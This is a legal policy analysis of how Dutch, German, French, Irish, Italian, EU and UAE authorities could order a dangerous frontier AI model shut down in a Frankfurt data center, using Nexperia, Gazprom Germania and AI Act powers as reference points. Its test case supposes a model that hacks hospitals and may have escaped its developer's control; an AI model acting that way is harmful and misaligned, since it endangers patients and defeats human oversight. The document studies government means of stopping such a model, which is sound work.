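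The law originally applied in war, the danger of war or related exceptional circumstances. The current version, quoted in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025), a record of written questions in the Dutch lower house, refers to keeping goods available in preparation for emergencies. The minister told members that the emergency need only be conceivable, and that no specific one has to be expected.

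The purpose of the Act is a bigger obstacle than its trigger, because an order must be necessary to keep goods available. The text does not require the goods under the order to be the ones at risk, so a minister could argue that switching off a data hall preserves the availability of hospital computers, which are also goods. No Dutch court has considered that argument. The other measures the Act lists count against it, because forbidding consumption and requiring maintenance both preserve the goods named in the order.

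The Act gives officials strong enforcement powers. Inspectors can enter business premises with police help and demand documents, and *Wet van 5 juli 1962* (Staatsblad, 1962) added a power to have goods examined. If the holder disobeys, the minister can have the work done at the holder's expense with the holder's own equipment, and the holder's staff must help. A minister could therefore make a data center's own engineers switch off the machines. Officials normally have to send a written warning first, but not in urgent cases. The original text also provides for compensation for losses and up to two years in prison for deliberate violations.

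### What happened to Nexperia

The government first used the Act on September 30, 2025, when Vincent Karremans, the Minister of Economic Affairs, issued an order to Nexperia. The company, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, and the Chinese company Wingtech has owned most of it since 2019.

Karremans told parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) that on September 18 the ministry received the first reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company that he controlled. On September 25 Karremans decided in principle to intervene, and on September 30 he issued the order. The preparation may have begun before September 18. The ministry had been discussing security concerns with Nexperia since late 2023, and the decree appointing the inspectors, Staatscourant's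 *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025), applied retroactively from August 1 without explaining that date.

The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) says the company could not relocate operations or dismiss executives without government approval. The order did not require Nexperia to stop any existing activity. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament of October 14, says the order let the minister block harmful decisions and did not affect ordinary production. In a second letter, on November 19, the ministry said production and exports had to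 continue. The case is therefore good evidence that a Dutch minister can impose binding restrictions on a private company in under two weeks, but not that he can shut one down.

The courts went much further than the minister. On October 1 some of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run, to open an inquiry. The chamber suspended Zhang that day or the next (the ministry has given both dates). After a hearing on October 6 and 7 it kept him suspended, appointed a director with a casting vote and put all but one of the shares under a court-appointed manager. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the inquiry was completely separate from the order. That is legally correct, but the state joined the case and supported the directors' requests, according to a government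 letter printed by the Tweede Kamer (2025).

A similar inquiry could help against an AI developer. Dutch law also lets a senior prosecutor, the advocate general at the court of appeal, request one in the public interest. If a Dutch company refused to stop a dangerous model, the court could suspend its directors and appoint someone willing to stop the model. The procedure applies only to companies formed in the Netherlands.

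China responded on October 4 by requiring licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, where the company cuts and packages many of the chips it makes in Europe. The resulting shortage stopped some customers' production lines, and The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* lists Honda among the carmakers affected. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after fifty days, as China began approving exports. He kept only a duty to tell the ministry about transfers of equipment and knowledge between Nexperia's sites.

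The court's measures outlasted the minister's order. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended. Wingtech's revenue fell 94 percent in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), and the company says it may seek compensation for its losses under an investment treaty. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). The Enterprise Chamber then further restricted Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors, possibly for a majority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to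 sound out investors* (2026). They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed doing so.

A government that shuts down a foreign developer's data halls risks a response like China's restriction of Nexperia's exports. The United States, for example, could restrict chip deliveries or cloud services. In the test case, that risk is smaller if American officials also want the model stopped.

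### Germany: trusteeship for energy companies

Germany's Energy Security Act dates from the oil crisis of 1973. The government used the first version to ban most private driving on four Sundays that winter. In September 2022, short of Russian gas, it used the current Act to restrict illuminated advertising at night. The government can therefore use a supply law to halt an activity if stopping it saves a scarce resource. In a serious electricity shortage, it could probably limit computing on the same grounds, but the order would have to end with the shortage.

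Germany's best-known intervention of 2022 was its trusteeship over Gazprom Germania, which traded and stored much of the country's gas. At the end of March, the Russian gas company Gazprom gave up this subsidiary, and an obscure new owner ordered its liquidation. On April 4, the economics ministry put the company under the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy and telecommunications. The agency took over the shareholders' voting rights and could dismiss managers and instruct their replacements.

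The ministry first based the trusteeship on the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, because the Energy Security Act had no trusteeship clause. Parliament added one in May, and the ministry made it the legal basis for the trusteeship in June. In November the state also took ownership of the company.

The ministry used the new clause for Rosneft Deutschland from the start. On September 16, 2022, it placed two German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under the same regulator. They owned shares in three refineries, including the one at Schwedt that supplies Berlin, and held about 12 percent of Germany's refining capacity. Each trusteeship order lasts up to six months, and the ministry has renewed this one repeatedly.

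Rosneft sued, but the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the government on March 14, 2023. It found that the subsidiaries' business was in real danger of collapse because banks, suppliers and customers were withdrawing. It also held that the ministry could act without hearing Rosneft first, since a warning would have given the company time to move money out of reach. Officials would have a similar reason not to warn an AI developer that might copy its model elsewhere.

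Trusteeship could be an effective way to stop a model, because the trustee would not have to persuade the developer. But the Energy Security Act allows it only for companies that run critical infrastructure in the energy sector, and only when the company may fail to do its job and so endanger supply. Data centers are not covered because they use energy rather than supply it. Parliament would have to extend the clause to computing and allow a trustee to close a service as well as protect it.

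Germany's broader powers are available only in a military crisis. The Economic Security Act of 1965 lets the government regulate the production, supply and use of industrial goods and services. Under Article 80a of the constitution, the government can use the act only in a state of tension, with parliament's specific consent, or in a state of defence, which follows an armed attack. Declaring a state of tension, which the constitution does not define, takes two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag, but a simple majority can approve the use of particular laws. A wave of AI-directed attacks on hospitals and power companies might persuade enough members to take either step, especially if they suspected a hostile state was responsible. The act would still be poorly suited to dealing with one developer in Frankfurt.

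### France: requisition without a war

France has a lower threshold for requisition. A military planning law of August 1, 2023, rewrote the requisition chapter of the Defence Code, which contained rules dating back to 1938. The Council of Ministers, chaired by the President, can now order a requisition when a present or foreseeable threat hangs over activities essential to the life of the nation, the protection of the population, French territory or the state's institutions. In urgent cases, the Prime Minister can order a requisition alone to protect national defence. Either order can cover any person, company, property or service needed to counter the threat. The government must pay, and it can requisition only when no other adequate means are available in time.

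French requisition law does not list a shutdown among the things officials can demand, but they can bring one about in two ways. They can requisition the data halls and leave the machines off, or they can requisition the services of the building's operator and tell its engineers to cut the tenant's power. In the second case, the engineers' work would be the service that counters the threat, so officials would not need to claim a shortage. That reading seems fairly natural, although France has not tried it on a data center.

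A prefect, the state's representative in each department, has a more modest power under the local government code. When there is an urgent threat to public order, health or safety and ordinary means are not enough, the prefect can requisition property or services and order "any useful measure" until the threat is over. Prefects have mostly used this power against strikes. In October 2010 a judge suspended an order requiring workers at the Grandpuits refinery, east of Paris, to return to work, because the order came close to restoring normal operations. The prefect issued a narrower order, and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, let it stand. An order against one tenant's data halls would therefore have a better chance of surviving in court than one against a whole building.

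The French government also blocked TikTok in New Caledonia, one of its Pacific territories, for about two weeks during riots in May 2024. It relied on a court-made doctrine that lets officials exceed their normal powers in exceptional circumstances. The Conseil d'État refused to lift the block while it was in force because the challengers had not shown that the matter was urgent.

In April 2025 the same court ruled the block unlawful. It accepted that a government could cut off an entire service if events were exceptionally serious, but only if the government set a time limit and showed that it could not immediately apply a milder measure. The government had done neither. An official who ignored those conditions might still keep an AI model offline for ten months before losing in court.

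### Ireland: few powers, quick legislation

Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, a larger share than in almost any other country. Yet Ireland has the weakest emergency powers over data center operations of the four countries.

The Fuels (Control and Supplies) Acts of 1971 and 1982 let the energy minister control the supply and distribution of fuel once the government decides that the common good requires it. The minister could direct diesel away from a data center's backup generators. That would matter only if the site had already lost grid power, and the order would require a fuel shortage.

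EirGrid, Ireland's grid operator, can make large customers reduce their demand or disconnect them, but only during an electricity shortage, as under the American grid rules. An EU regulation on electricity crises allows member states to override the market, for example by forced disconnection, only as a last resort, and such measures must be temporary and proportionate.

The Irish constitution provides for far-reaching emergency laws in wartime or armed rebellion, and both houses of parliament can extend this provision to a foreign war that affects the country's vital interests. Courts can hardly ever strike such laws down, but parliament must pass them first. The wartime act that let ministers control the economy by order lapsed in 1946.

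The Irish parliament can pass a law overnight. On the night of February 6, 2013, the government introduced a bill to liquidate the Irish Bank Resolution Corporation, which held the remains of two failed banks. By early morning, both houses had passed it and the President had signed it. The state owned the company, so nobody's property rights stood in the way, and officials had been drafting the bill for some time. A law that closed a private company's data centers would be easier to challenge. Still, a determined Irish government could more realistically shut them down by passing a law overnight than by using any existing fuel or electricity power.

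### What EU law allows

A state cannot escape EU law simply by mentioning national security. The Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that a security purpose alone does not make EU law inapplicable. The treaty exceptions are also narrower than they sound:

- Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU covers production of and trade in weapons and war material, which the member states listed in 1958. Ordinary data centers are not on the list.
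- Article 347 concerns war, serious international tension and grave internal disturbances. It tells member states to consult each other so that one country's measures do not disrupt the common market.
- Articles 36, 52 and 65 let states restrict trade, the establishment of companies and the movement of capital for reasons of public security. A stop order would usually rely on these.

An Irish oil dispute shows how a supply measure can pass the public security test. In 1982 the government used the fuel control law to make importers buy a share of their petrol from the state-owned Whitegate refinery. In *Campus Oil* (1984) the Court accepted that keeping a refinery operating could be a matter of public security, because a modern country cannot function without petroleum. It allowed the requirement only to the extent needed to meet the country's minimum needs.

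The Court was stricter in *Xella Magyarország* (2023). Hungary had blocked the sale of a quarry company, saying it needed to protect supplies of gravel, sand and clay. The Court held that a restriction on public security grounds requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and that the supply of building sand did not qualify. An order against a model that is attacking hospitals would easily meet that standard, but one based only on its maker's refusal to share test results might not.

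Even with a good reason, the order must be proportionate. It must be able to remove the danger, and there must be no milder measure that would work as well. Switching off one tenant's data halls is much easier to defend than closing a campus, and a court would ask why isolating the halls from the network was not enough.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business whenever a state acts within the scope of EU law. The EU Court of Justice said in *Sky Österreich* (2013) that governments may interfere with the freedom to conduct a business in many ways in the public interest. Taking property requires fair compensation in good time, while regulating its use generally does not. As under the US Fifth Amendment, officials would therefore have to pay for taking over data centers but probably not for temporarily shutting them down.

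The developer's legal structure affects which rights it can claim. If an American company leases the Frankfurt halls through a German subsidiary, the subsidiary can rely on EU freedom of establishment, and under *Xella* foreign ownership further up the chain does not remove that protection. If the American company holds the lease itself, it cannot make that argument. It generally cannot invoke the German constitution's property guarantee either, because that protects companies from Germany and the EU. It can still rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the possessions of any company within a member state's jurisdiction.

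### The Frankfurt halls

German emergency supply law would not stop the model, because the energy trusteeship does not cover data centers and the wartime laws have not been activated. Two ordinary statutes come closer to providing that power.

Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act lets the economics ministry, with the agreement of the foreign and finance ministries, restrict a single foreign trade transaction or require a particular action to avert a danger to Germany's essential security interests or public security. The ministry used the Act for the first months of the Gazprom Germania trusteeship. An order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into a regulation. The ministry could forbid a German data center operator to go on providing power and space to an American developer. If the developer's German subsidiary holds the lease, however, the Act is a poor fit because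 the subsidiary's dealings with the operator are domestic.

The other is police law, which in Germany belongs to the states. Hesse, where Frankfurt is, lets the police and local authorities take whatever measures are necessary against a concrete danger to public safety. They can order the person causing the danger to stop, and can also give orders to whoever physically controls its source. In a leased hall, that may well be the operator. An order naming the operator would largely solve its problem with the lease, because German contract law does not normally make a company pay damages for obeying a binding official order.

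German police law requires a likely harm, but not a shortage, an emergency declaration or a foreign connection. A model that has broken into a hospital's computer systems is a concrete danger, while one that frightened its testers may only raise a suspicion of danger. Lawyers would also dispute whether federal and EU rules on digital services leave room for a state police order. No German authority is known to have used police law against an AI model.

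A week after the Fukushima nuclear accident began in March 2011, the environment ministry of the German state of Hesse ordered the electricity company RWE to shut its Biblis power station for three months. The ministry was carrying out a federal decision to close Germany's oldest reactors while experts reviewed them. It used the Atomic Energy Act, which lets regulators halt a plant that poses a danger. RWE obeyed, then sued and won.

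In February 2013 the state's highest administrative court found the order unlawful because the ministry had not given RWE a hearing or shown that the plant itself had become more dangerous. RWE then sought more than €200 million in damages. By then parliament had changed the law, and Biblis never reopened. Officials who act against one company's AI model because another company's model caused a disaster could lose in court on similar grounds.

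A Dutch order might also apply in Frankfurt. Under the 1952 Act, a holder may have to comply at a place outside the Netherlands, and Karremans consulted Germany and Britain, where Nexperia has factories, about supervising his order there. If a Dutch company ran the Frankfurt building, a Dutch minister could in theory order it to change how it used the halls. German officials would have to cooperate, and a German government willing to do so would probably prefer to issue its own order.

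### The six facts

| | Netherlands: Goods Availability Act | Germany: energy trusteeship | Germany: Hessian police law | France: Defence Code requisition | Ireland: fuel control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who signs** | Any minister, with the economics minister's agreement | The economics ministry | The police or a local authority | The Council of Ministers, or the Prime Minister in urgent cases | The energy minister |
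| **What comes first** | A conceivable emergency in which goods could run short | A concrete danger that an energy company will fail to do its job | A concrete danger to public safety | A present or foreseeable threat to essential activities, and no other adequate means | A government decision that the common good requires fuel control |
| **Shortest documented time** | 12 days from first reports to order (Nexperia) | About four days from Gazprom's withdrawal, under the foreign trade law | No order against an AI model | No order against a data center | None for a data center; one night for a new law (2013) |
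| **What, and of whom** | Keeping or changing how holders use their property; stopping is untested | Control of an energy company's decisions; no data centers | Any necessary measure, by the developer or the operator | Property, services and labour, from anyone | Supply and distribution of fuel, by suppliers |
| **How long** | One year for Nexperia | Six months, renewable | Until the danger ends | Until the threat ends | Until the government ends fuel control |
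| **Who reviews** | The minister on objection, then the administrative courts | The Federal Administrative Court | The administrative courts in Hesse | The administrative courts, within 48 hours if a basic freedom is at stake | The Irish courts |

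## European cybersecurity, critical-infrastructure and AI rules

Europe's cybersecurity and AI laws name cloud providers, data centers and AI models, unlike its supply and requisition laws. One Italian provision lets the prime minister order equipment switched off.

### Italy's power to deactivate equipment

Article 5 of Italy's Decree-Law 105 of September 21, 2019 seems to be the closest thing in European law to an explicit shutdown power. It lets the prime minister order the total or partial deactivation of equipment or products used in vulnerable networks and systems, or in providing the services that depend on them. A decree-law takes effect at once but lapses unless parliament confirms it within 60 days. Parliament confirmed this one that November.

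According to a parliamentary dossier on the Italian Senate's website, the prime minister can order deactivation only when there is a grave and imminent risk to national security connected with the vulnerability of networks, information systems or computer services. The order must follow a decision of the Interministerial Committee for the Security of the Republic, a small group of senior ministers that the prime minister chairs. Deactivation must be indispensable and proportionate, and can last only as long as strictly necessary to remove or reduce the specific risk. The prime minister must, within 30 days, tell the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services.

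The government's original text also required a "cyber crisis", meaning an event that threatened national security or that no single ministry could handle by ordinary means. The lower house of parliament deleted that condition, so the prime minister does not have to prove that such a crisis exists. The committee can meet in a crisis, and the procedure does not require him to warn the company, so he could probably sign an order on the day he learned of the danger.

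The decree is less clear about whose equipment he can switch off. It created a "national cybersecurity perimeter" of public bodies and companies to protect the networks behind essential state functions and services that sustain basic civil, social or economic activity, according to the Italian Chamber of Deputies' *Conversione in legge del decreto-legge 21 settembre 2019, n. 105* (2019), the government's bill to confirm the decree. Certifico's *DL n. 105/2019* (2022), a consolidated text, shows that companies in the perimeter are notified individually and must report their networks to the national cybersecurity agency. The list of members is secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether a data center in Milan is on it. Article 5 mentions vulnerable networks in general, and a government lawyer could argue that it extends beyond the list. A company outside the perimeter would answer that the whole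 decree is about the perimeter.

Suppose the developer's model ran in Milan, and a hospital group on the list used it as a software agent. The model would be a product used in a protected network, so the prime minister could order it shut off. But if the model were attacking the hospitals from a rented data hall, the hospitals' network would be the vulnerable one. Deactivating equipment in the hospitals might protect patients' records, but the model would keep running. To stop it, the government would have to argue that the data hall was itself a vulnerable system, which would be more convincing if the model had escaped its developer's control.

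No prime minister is publicly known to have used article 5. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Italian government was worried about Russian antivirus software on state computers. Article 5 suited the problem well, but the government issued a new decree telling public bodies to replace the products. This suggests that ministers prefer a managed replacement when they have time for one, but it is little evidence of what they would do during an attack.

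An Italian order has no force in Frankfurt, where officials would look to the EU's general cybersecurity law instead.

### What NIS2 lets authorities order

NIS2 is a 2022 EU directive on the security of network and information systems. Each member state must pass its own law to implement it, so the powers described below belong to national authorities. The directive lists cloud computing providers and data center service providers among the "sectors of high criticality", alongside electricity and hospitals (European Union, 2022). Large firms in those sectors are "essential entities" and face the strictest supervision. A data center that a company runs only for its own needs does not count as a data center service.

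The directive almost certainly covers the operator of the Frankfurt building. It may also cover the developer, because its definition of cloud computing includes software that customers use remotely.

An authority can give an essential entity binding instructions, including measures needed to prevent or remedy an incident, and set deadlines for carrying them out. It can also order the entity to stop conduct that infringes the directive. It must normally send the entity its preliminary findings first and allow a reasonable time for a reply. It may skip that step in "duly substantiated cases" where waiting would hinder immediate action against an incident. An authority with good evidence could therefore issue an instruction within a day or so.

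If the company disobeys, the authority must set a further deadline before it can take harsher measures. If the company misses that deadline too, the authority can suspend, or ask a court or certifying body to suspend, a certification or authorisation covering some or all of the company's services. It can also ask for the chief executive to be temporarily banned from managerial functions. Both measures end as soon as the company complies. The directive's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Recital NIS2 133*, stresses how severe these measures are for companies and, ultimately, their users. The slower steps might take several weeks if a developer answered every letter on the last permitted day.

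Suspending a license generally could not shut down a data center, because European countries generally do not license companies to run computers. A data center may hold a security certificate that its customers insist on, and losing it would hurt its business, but the computers could keep running. The manager ban could be more effective, because a replacement chief executive might be willing to turn the model off. However, a court would normally have to impose the ban, and a developer run from California could ignore a ruling about its German subsidiary's director.

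A deeper difficulty is that running a dangerous model may not breach the directive. Companies must manage risks to the security of their own systems, limit the effect of incidents on their customers and on other services, and report significant incidents. An operator with sound locks, firewalls and backup power does not breach these duties because a tenant's model is dangerous. If the model has broken out of the developer's controls, the developer has probably had an incident in its own systems, and an instruction to isolate or halt the model is a natural remedy. If the developer is running the model exactly as it intends, and the model hacks other organisations such as hospitals, the case for such an instruction is much weaker. The authority could more easily instruct the hospitals to defend themselves.

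Under the directive, cloud and data center providers answer mainly to the member state where they have their main EU establishment, usually where they make their cybersecurity decisions. Several companies that run data centers in Frankfurt have their European headquarters in other countries. If this company were based in Amsterdam, German officials would have to ask their Dutch counterparts for help. The Dutch could refuse only on limited grounds, such as a disproportionate request or a threat to their own security, and would have to consult the Germans before refusing. The directive sets no deadline for this extra step.

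### Germany's version

Germany's law applying NIS2 took effect on December 6, 2025, more than a year after the October 2024 deadline. It put supervision in the hands of the Federal Office for Information Security, which can issue the orders described above. If a company still refuses to comply after a deadline, the office can report it to the federal authority that supervises the company's sector, which may suspend a permit or bar unreliable managers. This works for a regulated business such as an energy supplier, but a data center may not hold any permit that a federal authority could suspend. Local and state officials grant its planning and emissions permits, for reasons other than cybersecurity.

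A separate German power, which predates NIS2, may be more useful. To avert a concrete and significant danger to important networks, the federal office can order telecommunications providers with more than 100,000 customers to restrict, redirect or block traffic from the source of a disruption. It needs the Federal Network Agency's agreement. Such an order could stop the Frankfurt copy from reaching hospitals through the big German networks, without the developer's cooperation or a finding that the developer had broken any rule.

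That would isolate the model but leave it running. It would also miss some traffic, because a large data center buys connections from many carriers, some of which serve only a few hundred corporate customers. A police order from the Hessian authorities to the building's operator remains the better way to shut down the machines themselves. The network order could limit the damage while police deal with the hall.

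### The directive on critical entities

The EU adopted Directive 2022/2557 on the resilience of critical entities in the same month as NIS2. It covers physical threats such as sabotage, floods and terrorism, while NIS2 covers cybersecurity. Member states had until July 2026 to identify the companies whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services. Those companies must assess their risks, protect their sites and report disruptions. Authorities can inspect them and order them to correct a breach within a reasonable time.

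The Critical Entities Resilience Directive includes digital infrastructure among its sectors, but exempts it from the main resilience duties and the enforcement chapter, leaving those matters to NIS2. German officials therefore cannot use the directive to give orders to a data center, unless national law goes further than the directive requires. However, a company that a state identifies as critical under the directive automatically becomes an essential entity under NIS2, whatever its size.

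Even without the exemption, the directive would be an awkward basis for a stop order, because its purpose is to keep critical services running. A developer could cite it in its defence. If hospitals or banks depended on the Frankfurt building, officials would have to explain why closing all of it would not cause the kind of disruption the directive is meant to prevent.

### Asking a developer to withdraw a model

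The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, applies directly in every member state. It treats *models* (trained programs) differently from *systems* (the products built around them, such as chatbots or software agents). The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure from a model's provider, where necessary and appropriate:

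- steps to comply with the Act's duties on documentation, copyright and the like;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

A systemic risk is roughly one that could cause serious harm on a large scale, and the Act's preamble mentions offensive hacking and loss of human control as examples. The Act presumes that a model can pose such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that a frontier developer's model would easily pass.

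Compliance with the Commission's request is mandatory. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. A determined developer could still accept the fine and carry on, and Article 101 does not empower the Commission to send anyone to the data center.

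The Commission needs an evaluation before it asks for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but the clause on withdrawal does not mention one. Read literally, the text sets a lower threshold for the harsher measure. In an emergency, the Commission could cite this wording to justify withdrawing a model without evaluating it. The developer would argue that this was disproportionate, and a judge would probably take the argument seriously.

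The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, before starting an evaluation. The Commission can then appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, but it must state its reasons and set a deadline. No article specifies how long the whole process should take, but several weeks would be quick if the developer was not cooperating. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting any measure, but this is optional, and in the test case there is little left to discuss.

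The developer also has a right to be heard, which the Act borrows from EU product safety rules. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond, but waive that period when a measure is urgent. A withdrawal request without an evaluation would therefore normally take about two weeks. An urgent one might take a few days, though the Commission has no record of moving that fast on AI.

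These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. A July law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems but did not change the August date for models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's visible steps since then have been preparatory. Its rules on evaluations and fines took effect on August 10 and cover expert selection, written observations and access to the file, as described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission is not publicly known to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply, which could give those developers another ground for objecting.

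### How national authorities deal with risky systems

For AI systems, the Act relies largely on national market surveillance authorities, which also remove unsafe consumer products from sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, and could allow as little as one day. If the company does nothing, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system on its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object.

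The procedure depends on finding a breach, but most breaches are not yet possible because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A recital in Springlex (2024), an unofficial copy of the Act, applies the procedure to three groups: high-risk systems that present a risk, prohibited systems, and risky systems that break the transparency rules. The European Commission's *Article 82* lets an authority act against a dangerous system that complies with the Act, but only if the system is high-risk. The high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring, credit and policing, so an agent that breaks into hospitals may not fall into any of the three groups, and German inspectors could have no breach to cite.

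The German authority may not be the right inspector. Under Article 75 of the EU AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose model and product come from the same company. The developer in the test case runs its own model, so if it also built the agent, the German authority can only ask the AI Office to look into the matter. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. If a German firm had licensed the model and built its own agent, the German authority would keep the case.

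The AI Office may move faster on its own initiative. The new provision, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, gives it all the powers of a national market surveillance authority. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, adds that the office can now inspect sites, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalty payments, which would put more pressure on a stubborn developer than a single fine. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, only the EU's Court of Justice can review the office's decisions, so the developer could not look for a sympathetic national judge.

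### Why these powers stop sales and leave machines running

All of these AI Act measures concern a product's place on the market. The Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply of a system. Recall goes further and can include disabling a system that customers already use, but its definition still depends on there being customers. The scope provision, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are established. The Commission therefore has influence over a California company that sells to Europeans from Texas, but much less over a data center in Frankfurt that serves only Americans.

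Italy's data protection authority, which enforces a different EU law, has used this kind of power quickly against two AI services. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. OpenAI restored the service on April 28. In January 2025 the authority restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek two days after asking the company for information. Neither action required anyone to shut down computers, and both services kept running in the rest of the world.

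Keeping a model in-house may not take it outside the Act. The European Commission explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission could therefore claim authority over a frontier model that only the developer's own staff and agents use. This argument rests on the Act's preamble, which guides judges but does not bind them. It would not extend to a training run, since the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

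Even when the Act applies, the Commission cannot use it to order the operator of the Frankfurt building to cut the power, because the operator neither supplies the model nor uses it. EU product rules let market surveillance authorities require online service providers to restrict access to a website or app when a serious risk remains and nothing else has worked. That could cut off users without the developer's help, but a model that needed no users could keep running.

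Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This is a requirement for the product's design and gives no official the right to use the button. Perez found binding stopping requirements in only seven of the forty AI instruments he surveyed, and complains that such clauses rarely specify who may use them.

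In the case of the Frankfurt copy, the Commission could therefore get the model off the European market in perhaps two weeks if the developer gave in to the threat of fines, but it could not make the model stop. The German network order would contain some of the damage sooner, and a NIS2 instruction might cover the machines themselves if officials could treat the model's behaviour as a security incident.

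### The six facts

| | Italy: article 5 | NIS2, as applied in Germany | AI Act: article 93 | AI Act: article 79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who signs** | The prime minister, on a ministerial committee's decision | The Federal Office for Information Security, or the authority of the provider's main EU establishment | The European Commission | The national market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for a developer's own systems |
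| **What comes first** | A grave and imminent risk to national security from vulnerable networks | An incident to prevent or remedy, or a breach of the directive | A finding that the measure is necessary and appropriate; an evaluation for measures against systemic risk | An evaluation that finds a breach |
| **Shortest time** | No known use; probably the same day | No known order to halt a model; about a day if urgent, weeks for a suspension | No known use; days if urgent, about two weeks otherwise, months with an evaluation | No known use; weeks, or up to four months for the AI Office's first reply |
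| **What, and of whom** | Switching off equipment or products in the networks concerned | Security measures, by cloud and data center providers | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, by its provider | Correcting, withdrawing or recalling a system, by the company responsible for it |
| **How long** | As long as strictly necessary | Until the company complies | No fixed limit | Provisional, until the objection period ends or the Commission decides |
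| **Who reviews** | Italian administrative courts; a parliamentary committee receives a report | Administrative courts | The EU's Court of Justice | National courts, or the Court of Justice for the AI Office's decisions |

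## Executive powers in the Gulf states

In Abu Dhabi, unlike in Frankfurt, the government could probably shut down a developer's data halls without relying on any statute, because state-backed companies control most of what a large data center needs, including land and power lines. Gulf emergency laws are also broad, though declaring an emergency in the United Arab Emirates requires more signatures than outsiders tend to assume.

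The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with a hereditary ruler. The rulers have always chosen Abu Dhabi's ruler as President. The federation handles defence and telecommunications. Each emirate controls its own land, and in practice the larger ones run their own electricity systems.

### The day firefighters cut the power

On March 1, 2026, Iranian missiles and drones hit targets in the UAE in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes on Iran. At about 4:30 p.m., objects struck a data center run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and started a fire. AWS wrote on its status page that the fire department "shut off power to the facility and generators" and that it was waiting for permission to turn the power back on, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS still lacked that permission according to Tom's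 Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026).

A fire response seems to be the only documented case of a Gulf authority switching off a commercial data center. The firefighters cut both the grid supply and the backup generators, which an American utility could not do, and the site could not restart without official consent. Firefighters in Dallas would have done the same at a fire. The episode shows how quickly an operator complies when the danger is obvious, but it is little evidence of what would happen in a dispute over what the computers are doing.

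AWS did not say which law the firefighters used. Press reports also disagree about which emirate was involved. 404 Media places the strikes in and around Dubai, while Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* (2026) places the damaged site in Abu Dhabi. The emirate matters because the federal civil defence law leaves each emirate's own powers in place.

That federal law, the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (8) of 2025* (2025), took effect two months before the strikes. It covers any natural or man-made event that threatens life or disrupts society, which is wide enough to include an AI model attacking hospitals. But the new civil defence authority's tasks are mostly planning, prevention and rescue, and no clause expressly lets it cut a site's electricity. The previous authority could use private property in an emergency and pay for any damage, according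 to Mondaq's *Understanding the New Civil Defence Authority and Its Regulations*. The 2025 law repealed that arrangement and has no similar clause.

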